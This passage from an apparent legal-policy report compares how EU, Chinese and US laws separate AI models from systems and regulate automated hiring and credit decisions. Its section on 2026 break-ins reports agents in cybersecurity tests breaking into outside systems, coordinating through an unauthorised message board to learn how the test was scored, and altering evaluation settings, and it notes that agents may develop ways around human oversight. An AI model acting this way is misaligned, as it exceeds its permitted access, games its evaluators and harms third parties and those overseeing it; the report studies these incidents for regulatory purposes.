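Sun and colleagues report that the defendants blamed the model, arguing that any large language model could write sexual text and that the app merely gave users access to this ability. The court instead treated the prompts, the safety settings and the design of the app as evidence that the developers had deliberately encouraged sexual conversations. Under Sun and colleagues' test, all three belong to the system.

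Hacker and Holweg suggest that investigators test the defendants' argument by giving the original model, if someone has kept a copy, the same messages without the app's additions. Suppose the original model produced obscene replies in 2 per cent of the sampled chats and the app did so in 29 per cent. The app's developers would then be responsible for most of the difference. If both figures were 29 per cent, the defence would be much stronger, although the developers would still have chosen to sell the service.

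The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal in January and May 2026. It adjourned the first hearing partly to consider whether it needed expert evidence on the technology, and gave its final judgment on 3 December. Liu (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, reports that the sentences stayed the same but the offence changed from "producing" obscene material to "producing and disseminating" it. Prosecutors had originally charged one defendant only with dissemination.

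The difference between "producing" and "disseminating" is close to that between a system and a model. "Producing" suits the view that the app's developers caused the text to exist, while "disseminating" could also describe a firm that passes on text from someone else's model. The reports of the appeal do not include the court's reasons, so it is unclear how far the judges accepted this distinction. The verdict also does not clear the model's developer, who was not a defendant.

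Another Chinese court was more explicit about control. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a case in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, where six people ran a service that produced sexual chats and more than 370,000 still images. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within the framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. It gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none of them appealed.

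A judge in the Yuyao case described the defendants as having "trained" a general tool to produce obscene material. Some of what they did, such as rewriting system prompts and creating character profiles, would not count as training in the technical sense because it does not change the model's weights. The loose wording did no harm here because the court's reasoning depended on control. If a law imposed duties only on people who train models, the same wording could extend those duties to anyone who writes a prompt.

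### ChatGPT in Italy: an order that reached only the service

Italy's data protection authority thought OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis under the GDPR for collecting and using personal data to train the model behind ChatGPT, but its 2023 order applied only to the service. Sun and colleagues note that, when the service returned, OpenAI did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated that data.

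The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Fining a company for unlawful training does not remove a person's data from a model's weights. Retraining the model without that data might remove it, but would be very expensive.

OpenAI provided both the model and the service, so the authority did not have to choose between two companies. If an Italian bank had built a chatbot on OpenAI's model, the bank could have complied with an order to switch off the chatbot or delete customers' files from its retrieval database, but not with an order to retrain the model. The authority could have used Sun and colleagues' test to identify which company was able to act, but not to decide what to do about personal data in the weights.

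### Clearview AI: restrictions on the database but not the algorithm

The American company Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. Its software uses a trained model to turn each photograph into a list of numbers that represents the face. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. When a customer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software compares the picture's list with those in a database and returns the closest matches. By 2024, Clearview had collected more than 50 billion facial images from social media and other public websites.

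Under Sun and colleagues' test, the weights that convert a face into numbers belong to the model, while the stored lists belong to the system because they are records of people's faces, not trained parameters. Clearview made a similar distinction in its defence, arguing that the algorithm was a neutral tool, separate from the database.

The 2022 settlement of the American Civil Liberties Union's US lawsuit against Clearview followed that line. Clearview did not admit liability, but agreed not to give most private US businesses access to its database, and to deny access to any organisation in Illinois for five years. It could still sell the algorithm without the database. A shop that bought the algorithm could search its own photographs of customers, but not use Clearview's collection to identify a stranger.

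This sensibly addressed the most obvious harm, since the software cannot find someone whose face is not in the database. But Clearview had also trained its system on as many as three billion images, and the settlement did not restrict the trained algorithm. So if the objection was to taking people's photographs without permission, the company kept part of the benefit of doing so.

Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia concluded that the stored lists were biometric data about identifiable people, so the company could not operate there, whatever it called the parts of its product. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law explain most of the contrast with the United States. A clearer definition of a model would have shown which parts of the product the settlement left alone, but it would not have determined whether a list of numbers was personal data.

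### An agent's tools, memory and permissions

Agents make the boundary of a system harder to find. Sun and colleagues count an agent as a system and list memory stores, planning modules and mechanisms for using tools among its usual components, but they later leave open whether the tools themselves are part of the system.

A tool and an agent's access to it can fall on different sides of the system's boundary. For example, a recruitment agent might book interviews through an online calendar. The software that connects the agent to the calendar is a component of the system, and the agent's permission to make bookings is part of the configuration. The calendar itself may belong to an unrelated company, in which case it is more natural to treat it as part of the environment, like the road a self-driving car uses. If the agent's vendor also supplies the calendar, the vendor controls both, so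 there is less reason to separate them.

Permissions can matter more than any change to the model. An agent that is only allowed to draft rejections needs a person to send them. If the employer lets it send them, the weights and training compute stay the same, but a mistake reaches applicants without anyone seeing it first.

Training can blur the distinction between model and system. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat giving a model access to tools as a change to the system, but fine-tuning it to use tools as a change to the model. A vendor that does both for the same product has therefore changed both the model and the system.

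Memory causes a similar difficulty. Some products store facts about a user and add them to later requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this changes the model's input and not the model itself, although it may count as adapting the system. For example, the recruitment agent might record that a manager rejected three candidates with career breaks, and then start to leave such candidates off its shortlists. The agent's behaviour would have changed even though nobody had retrained the model.

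If an agent learns to exclude people with career breaks, that could be a substantial modification under the EU AI Act if the provider had not planned for the change and it affected compliance. The Act exempts changes in systems that keep learning if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. Documenting only that the agent "adapts to each manager's preferences" should not be enough, because an assessor could not tell from such a broad description that the agent may learn to exclude these people.

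Nannini and colleagues describe several other ways in which an agent, once in use, can go beyond the behaviour its provider originally assessed. It may find uses for its tools that the provider did not expect, combine them to do work outside its documented purpose, or develop ways around human oversight. Schnurr adds that the purpose of a general-purpose or agentic system is hard to identify in the first place, which makes its risk category uncertain. A single request could turn an office assistant with access to email and personnel files into a recruitment tool.

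### The break-ins of 2026

Two sets of incidents show how a model's behaviour can combine with its surroundings. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

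Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

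The Anthropic incidents involved at least three components. The weights gave the models their skills and their tendency to carry on, the instructions contained a false description of the situation, and the network settings gave the models access to real targets. On Sun and colleagues' test, only the weights belong to the model. A more cautious model might have stopped, and proper network isolation would have kept the models from reaching the outside systems. An investigator who examined only the weights or only the network would have found a real fault but missed another.

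The number of systems in the OpenAI case is also unclear. If all the agents ran on the same weights, a law about models would have applied to one model, however many copies were running. Under a law about systems, each agent could count as a separate system, or the whole group could count as one. The EU's definition does not limit a system to a single agent, but the Act has no rule for counting systems.

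Sun and colleagues' definition allows a system to contain several models, joined by its configuration. OpenAI's configuration was meant to keep the agents apart, but they came together through their own behaviour. On a strict reading, they remained 1,200 separate systems, and a firm could test each one without examining the group. It makes more sense to treat the whole test environment as one system, because OpenAI started the agents, supplied their computers and could stop them.

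Even the configuration was not fixed. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of a related incident on 19 July, in which five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers and change the evaluation's settings. A description of the system written that morning could therefore have been wrong by the evening. For agents like these, a provider needs to document what the agents can change as well as the settings it gave them.

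NIST partly treats a group of agents as a separate object by giving such groups their own security overlay. But the overlays are only a proposal, and they make nobody responsible for a group. Courts may have to address that responsibility first. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026).

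OpenAI controlled all the agents in its test, but in ordinary use, interacting agents may belong to companies that have no contract with each other. Suppose an employer's agent offers an applicant an interview and withdraws the offer if nobody replies within ten minutes. The applicant's own agent checks for messages once an hour. The applicant loses the interview even though both agents work as their vendors intended. Under the EU AI Act, the two agents would most naturally count as separate systems with separate providers, and neither provider would have a clear duty to test them together.

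## US state laws that regulate automated decisions

A law can avoid many arguments about where a model or a system ends by regulating the decisions that software helps make. Colorado and California have done this in rules due to apply from 1 January 2027, and California also has separate regulations on automated decisions in employment. Texas and Illinois still define AI, much as the OECD does, but their main rules for private employers forbid using it to discriminate.

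### The Colorado act that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision, such as whom to hire or lend to, or were a substantial factor in making one. A company had to work out whether its software was AI, which depended on the word "infers" in the Act's definition, and how much the software contributed to the decision. The law blog Byte Back (2026) calls the Act the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers, who had to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by their systems. Most deployers also needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments.

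Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 only after publicly asking the legislature to revisit it, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers postponed its start date from February to June 2026 but repeatedly failed to agree on changes. A working group that Polis convened in autumn 2025 then wrote a replacement, which the legislature adopted largely intact as SB 26-189 before the old act had applied to any decision. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

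Colorado's new law regulates software based on the decision it influences. Companies must explain that decision, but they no longer have a duty to prevent a discriminatory one. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the law as moving the focus from technology to real-world outcomes, which is true of what triggers the law but less true of the duties it imposes.

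### The five tests in the new law

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, that passes five tests.

The technology must first process personal data. Colorado uses its privacy act's definition of that term, which excludes publicly available information. A tool that scored job applicants only from their public web pages might therefore not be covered.

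The system must also use computation to generate an output, such as a prediction, a ranking or a score. This test does not require inference, so the bank analyst's hand-written scorecard meets it, as do boosted trees. The legislature excluded calculators, databases, spell-checkers and other everyday tools by name. It excluded spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning. A spreadsheet may therefore be excluded if a clerk reads an applicant's points from it and considers what they mean, but loan software that applies the same formula automatically is not excluded.

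The third test is whether someone uses the output "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. A tool is not ADMT if a person uses it solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for what the signed text calls "human review of administrative processing". The "of" looks like a mistake for "or", which the law firm Davis Polk uses in its paraphrase. Read literally, the exclusion would cover much less, because choosing between job applicants, for example, would not normally count as administrative processing.

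Another exclusion covers chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations. It applies only if nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for a consequential decision, and its usage policy forbids that use. Schnurr's personnel staff, who ask a general-purpose assistant to compare candidates, would probably lose this exclusion because they intend to use the answers in hiring. The employer would then have a deployer's duties. The assistant's developer would not have to supply documentation for that use unless it had sold or configured the product for it.

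The output must also "materially influence" the decision. This means it must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", or more than a negligible one, and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. According to Mondaq, this is a higher bar than the 2024 act's "substantial factor", which only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering it. A score that a recruiter looked at and then ignored might have met the old test but would not meet the new one.

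Finally, the decision must be consequential, meaning that it concerns someone's access, eligibility, selection or pay in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. A decision about prices or other terms also counts if it is likely to substantially limit someone's access. Advertising, search, content moderation, fraud prevention and routine scheduling do not count.

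The new law therefore covers more kinds of technology than the old one, but requires the technology to have more influence on the decision. It also makes software changes easier to handle. Colorado does not require an assessment that could go out of date, so an employer that lowers a screener's cut-off does not face the EU's question of whether the change is a substantial modification. If the screener materially influences a rejection, the applicant is entitled to an explanation whichever cut-off or version the employer used. The developer must tell its customers about material updates, which can include changes to the model's parameters, the surrounding software or the default settings.

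### How much influence is enough

The legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence" through rules. In its August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two standards.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if it has a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact", so an employer cannot treat a score as de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not substantial, which may be the case if independent factors "played a significantly larger role".

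Suppose an employer weights interviews at 80 per cent and a tool's score at 20 per cent, and hires applicants whose combined score is at least 70.

| | Interview | Tool | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 69 | 60 | 67.2 | Rejected |
| Second applicant | 72 | 50 | 67.6 | Rejected |

The first applicant would have passed with a score of 75 from the tool, so the tool's score affected the outcome and Standard 1 would very probably cover the rejection. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviews had four times the weight and also pointed to rejection. That argument is much weaker for the second applicant, whose interview score was above 70 and whose total fell below the cut-off only because of the tool's score.

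Under both standards, the department would presume material influence when three conditions are met. First, the output must be about the person and must constrain the options, set a threshold, or produce something like a rank, score or recommendation. Second, the decision-maker must have reviewed the output, or someone must have used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. Third, the decision must be consistent with the output. The law firm Fisher Phillips says this description fits most résumé-ranking software, and that the presumption would apply to a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list.

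Under Standard 1, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter had recorded a judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it could show that a knowledgeable recruiter with authority to decide had independently reviewed other substantial information, and that the outcome was consistent with it. Standard 2 is easier for employers to meet, because a recruiter can see the score first and still claim to have reached an independent view.

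According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the department chose Standard 2 in a revised draft of 6 October. The Chamber supported that choice but objected to the presumption. It argued that an experienced recruiter will often agree with an accurate tool, so agreement does not prove that the tool influenced the recruiter. The Chamber is right about causation, but the employer, unlike a rejected applicant, has the records of how the recruiter worked, so it is reasonable to expect the employer to produce them.

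Crenshaw also asked the department to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because they exercise no discretion. The law would then no longer cover the hand-written scorecard. The statute gives little support for this exclusion, since the legislature required only computation and listed the simple tools it wanted to exclude.

The department's examples are harder to reconcile. In the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a housing charity uses covered ADMT to find that an applicant's income is above a fixed limit of $75,000. Yet under Standard 1, a school could rebut the presumption by showing that it had relied on a documented, consistently applied cut-off for grades. One possible distinction is between a cut-off that staff apply to a known fact and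 one that software applies to a figure it has calculated, but the department would need to state this explicitly.

### Duties dropped and kept

Colorado dropped the 2024 act's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The remaining duties mainly concern information:

- A developer must give deployers a description of the intended and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for use and human review.
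- A deployer must tell people that it uses covered ADMT. A prominent public notice is enough.
- After a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it.
- That person can then correct factual errors in their data and ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". They cannot demand a correction of a score or prediction.
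- Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

The department's August draft would also require a company that builds another firm's ADMT into its own product to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. This would help a screener's vendor learn about weaknesses in the underlying model, if that model counts as covered ADMT.

None of these duties requires anyone to test how a score and a cut-off work together. In the earlier example of 200 job applicants, the cut-off favoured group A although both groups had the same average score. An impact assessment under the 2024 act should have led the employer to look for this problem. Under the new law, the employer can send every rejected applicant an accurate explanation without ever comparing the groups. In its August notice, the department asked whether developers should have to disclose their test results,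 or disclose that they had not tested.

The applicants could still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. The new act requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's part in the violation. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. The act also voids contract terms that protect a company from liability for its own discriminatory use of ADMT (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor therefore cannot use its standard contract to make the employer pay for the vendor's share of the fault.

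Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and explanation duties, so individuals cannot sue over violations of them. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly.

Some of the listed areas also have large exemptions. Most of the act does not apply to health-care providers and insurers covered by the federal health-privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Lenders can meet the new notice duty by adding the missing information to notices that federal credit law already requires.

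### The unfinished rules and xAI's lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and individual rights by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The department held its hearing on 26 October but does not appear to have published final rules by early December. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups objected at the hearing to the short deadline. Crenshaw had asked for at least twelve months after publication. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", an offer that would not bind a later attorney general.

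The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended. It is unclear how far the suspension extends to SB 26-189, which replaced that act. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine expected the new act to take effect on time unless the lawsuit delayed it. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as its start date.

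The federal government has also continued to object to the old law. A Trump administration proposal in July mentioned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### The case for the narrower law and the objections

In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the bill's sponsors argued that people who lose a job, a home or health care because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes. They also said it would not be onerous for developers or businesses. James Coleman, the Senate president and one of the sponsors, called the bill the result of years of work to find the right framework.

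This argument is good when the problem is a wrong fact. If a screening tool rejects a nurse because it missed three years of her work history, she can find the error in the explanation and ask for a review. She can do much less about a tool that reads her record correctly but systematically favours another group, because she sees only her own result.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the child-advocacy group Fairplay called the draft rules a positive step, but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's Kara Williams testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". Under Standard 2, for example, if an employer successfully argues that a score was a minor factor, the applicant loses the explanation, the right to correct errors and the human review,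 and may not learn that a score was used.

### California's two sets of regulations

California's privacy regulations also use the term ADMT, but define it more narrowly, as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business substantially replaces a human when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

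A manager who approves 200 rejections without opening a file would not meet this test. If the same manager read each application and could overrule the score, the tool would not be ADMT in California, even if the manager almost always agreed with the score. Under Colorado's presumption, each agreement would be a reason to think the tool had influenced the result.

California's privacy regulations apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act, which are those that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no minimum size and also covers non-profit organisations. But California gives people more rights where its rules apply. A business must explain its automated decision-making technology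 before using it, and must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. There is an exception for hiring tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment-discrimination regulations, drew the boundary much more widely. Its rules, in effect since October 2025, define an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, including being hired. The process can use AI, but ordinary algorithms and statistics also count. The rules exclude word processors, spreadsheets and similar tools only if they do not make the decision.

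These regulations apply California's existing discrimination law to such systems. An employer can be liable for a screening system that disadvantages a protected group without justification, even if nobody intended that effect and a person made the final choice. The employer must keep the relevant records for four years. A court can consider whether the employer tested the system for bias, so employers have a reason to test even though the regulations, unlike New York City's hiring law, do not require a yearly audit.

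### Texas and Illinois: AI definitions with a ban on discrimination

The Texas and Illinois definitions both follow the OECD's in requiring a system to infer how to generate its outputs. As in the EU, this makes it difficult to decide whether systems that use hand-written rules count as AI, but the European Commission's guidelines do not apply in either state.

Texas and Illinois place very different requirements on employers. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A difference in results between groups is not enough by itself to prove intent. In Illinois, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers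 must give notice that they use AI for these purposes, and they cannot use zip codes as a substitute for a protected characteristic such as race.

Suppose the screener that selected 30 people from group A and 10 from group B used a trained model, and the groups differed by race. Those figures alone would not establish a violation of the Texas act. In Illinois, they would give the rejected applicants strong initial evidence of a discriminatory effect, although the employer could still defend its criteria. If the employer had used hand-written scoring rules instead, the AI clause of the Illinois Human Rights Act might not apply. The applicants might then not be entitled to notice about AI, but the rest of the act would still protect them against discrimination.

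### The screener under five laws

The same screener can meet one state's definition but not another's. Suppose a large employer uses the job-application screener with a trained model and a cut-off of 70, and a manager approves the rejections in bulk. In each of the last three columns, one feature of this arrangement is different.

| Law | Original screener | A qualified person reads every file and can overrule the score | The tool only sorts files by vacancy, and staff choose | Hand-written points replace the trained model |
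|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Covered | Often covered, but the employer may rebut the presumption | Probably not covered | Covered |
| California privacy regulations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| California employment regulations | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Texas act | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Illinois employment law | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

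The sorting column is for a tool that uses a trained model to match each CV to a vacancy without rating the applicant. In Colorado, this is probably just routing. If the tool put the strongest applicants first, it would be ranking them, and the law would probably apply even if staff called the feature "sorting". It is less clear whether matching a CV to a vacancy "facilitates" the decision under California's employment regulations. It could if a wrong match meant the right recruiter never saw the application.

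An employer can take its hiring system outside California's privacy regulations on automated decisions by having a person genuinely review its output, and perhaps outside the Illinois AI clause by replacing a trained model with a formula. Human review should at least mean that someone reads applications carefully, but switching to a formula may not help applicants, since it can reject the same people.

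A law's coverage is also a poor guide to how much it protects people. The Texas act covers the screener in three of the four versions but requires little of an employer that did not intend to discriminate. California's privacy regulations cover only two versions but can give the applicant an explanation and sometimes an appeal.

### Simple software inside, other harms outside

In Colorado, a bank would have to explain a refusal whether its software used a hand-written points system, logistic regression or boosted trees. The EU AI Act probably gives no right to an explanation if the software used a hand-written points system.

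Australia's Robodebt calculation would also meet most of Colorado's criteria. It processed personal data, produced a figure by computation and largely determined what people owed in connection with public benefits, an area the law lists. But a deployer must be "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency, though it could include a contractor running the scheme. The agency could also argue that recovering overpayments is fraud prevention, which Colorado excludes. That argument should fail if the scheme only recalculated entitlements and didn't look for signs of fraud.

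Other harms fall outside these laws because they involve no decision about an identifiable person. For example, a landlord's software might use local vacancy rates and competitors' prices to raise the rent on every empty flat. Many people could then be unable to afford the flats, but the software would not have assessed those people or used their personal data. Catastrophic risks of the kind that SB 53 addresses usually fall outside these laws for the same reason.

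The list of areas leaves further gaps. Colorado's employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. A delivery app could therefore use a score to remove an independent contractor, ending that person's main source of income, without making a consequential decision about employment. The law also excludes advertising. If software shows a job advertisement mostly to men, many women will never apply, so they will receive no rejection that must be explained under Colorado's law. California's employment regulations can cover this case because they list targeted job advertising as a use of an automated-decision system.

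## When a human stands between the output and the outcome

California's privacy regulations do not cover a hiring tool if a qualified person reviews its output and can overrule it, and Colorado's law may not apply if the tool's output made little difference to the decision. These thresholds are sensible because a law on automated decisions should not cover every recruiter who consults a spreadsheet. But they also give employers some control over whether the law applies to them.

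An employer that uses software to score job applicants can add a reviewer who reads the applications and sometimes disagrees with the software. Or it can merely say in its hiring policy that scores are "one factor among several" while recruiters go on approving whatever the software suggests. This costs almost nothing, whereas a real reviewer costs money and may change who gets the job. An outsider can't tell the two employers apart, because they use the same software and send rejected applicants the same email.

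### New York City's threshold

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated hiring tools whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". It requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

The City Council did not say how much assistance is substantial. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, answered that in a rule that took effect in July 2023. Under the rule, an employer reaches the threshold only if it does one of three things:

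- It relies solely on the tool's output and considers no other factors.
- It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The law firm Proskauer said the proposed version of this rule narrowed the law's wording. According to Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, an employer that uses a tool in any other way apparently needs no audit. The invented weights below show how the rule would treat employers that use the same screener.

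| How the employer uses the score | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below 70 before any interview | Yes | Nothing else counts at that stage |
| Score 50 per cent, interview 50 per cent | No | The score does not outweigh the interview |
| Score 40 per cent, interview 60 per cent | No | The interview has more weight |
| Score 40 per cent, three interview marks at 20 per cent each | Yes | The score outweighs each of the other criteria |
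| Recruiter wants to invite the applicant, but a low score prevents it | Yes | The score overrules a person |

The third and fourth employers give the score and the interview the same total weights, but only the fourth needs an audit, because it lists three interview marks separately. Many recruiters don't use percentages, so nobody can calculate whether the score weighed more than the interview.

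The rule also requires a computer to have at least partly chosen the inputs and their relative importance. A tool that applies point values set by people is therefore outside the law, even if the employer relies on nothing else.

Where the law requires an audit, it is useful because it can reveal differences between groups that average scores miss. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each group's share by the highest share. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, both groups had the same average score and the overall median was 60, but 30 per cent of group A and only 10 per cent of group B scored above 60. The New York calculation therefore gives group B a ratio of 0.33. If the groups were men and women, the employer would have to publish that ratio, although the law sets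 no minimum for it.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for them in October and November 2023. The students behaved like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

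Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample was mainly firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why they found nothing. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have sent its notices by email. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the audit on an obscure page of its website, or have decided not to publish it. Some of these are breaches and others are lawful, but the public cannot tell which applies from the website. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can confirm that an employer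 complied but not that it failed to.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study does not establish how many of those 23 used a tool and relied on the human-involvement threshold. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers could use identical models and have different legal duties, depending on how much influence each gives the model. They also found no vendor whose tool seemed to fully replace human discretion in hiring, so the law's reach depends almost entirely on what counts as substantial assistance.

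The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that mark, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination case. Such a case can cost much more than the fines under Local Law 144, which total at most $547,500 for a year of daily violations.

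Some employers responded to the law by giving up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing it, Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One firm told Wright and colleagues that it still used the tools for jobs outside the city.

### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the department's policies, and made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, posing as applicants with a complaint. Three quarters of those calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law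 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm advises employers on bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.

The auditors also repeated the department's check of 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one. These included doubts about the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who carried them out and how companies had posted the results.

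However, all 32 companies had already published an audit. The comparison is good evidence that the department read those audits carelessly, but it can't show how many employers that didn't publish an audit should have. The department is unlikely to find out through complaints, because applicants learn about a tool mainly from the employer's notice, and an employer that thinks the law doesn't cover it doesn't send one.

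The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller's auditors concluded that it has that power and rarely uses it.

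Enforcement may have improved since then. The department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and its commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making one of his priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). With more staff, the department could demand hiring records from employers that have published nothing, but it would still have to prove how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, perhaps a year later.

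### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

A similar problem arises under Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows solely automated decisions only under certain conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. If a bank clerk signs every refusal, the bank can argue that its decisions are not solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem by looking for the decision at an earlier step in the process.

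In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused credit to a consumer because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* reports that the consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. According to National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition Automated Decision Making Applies Credit Scoring*, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because any harm came from the lender's independent choice.

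The Court rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Its reasoning took the conditions of Article 22 one at a time:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement, so this condition was met at the agency, whatever happened later at the bank.
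3. The decision must significantly affect the person. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score itself had that effect.

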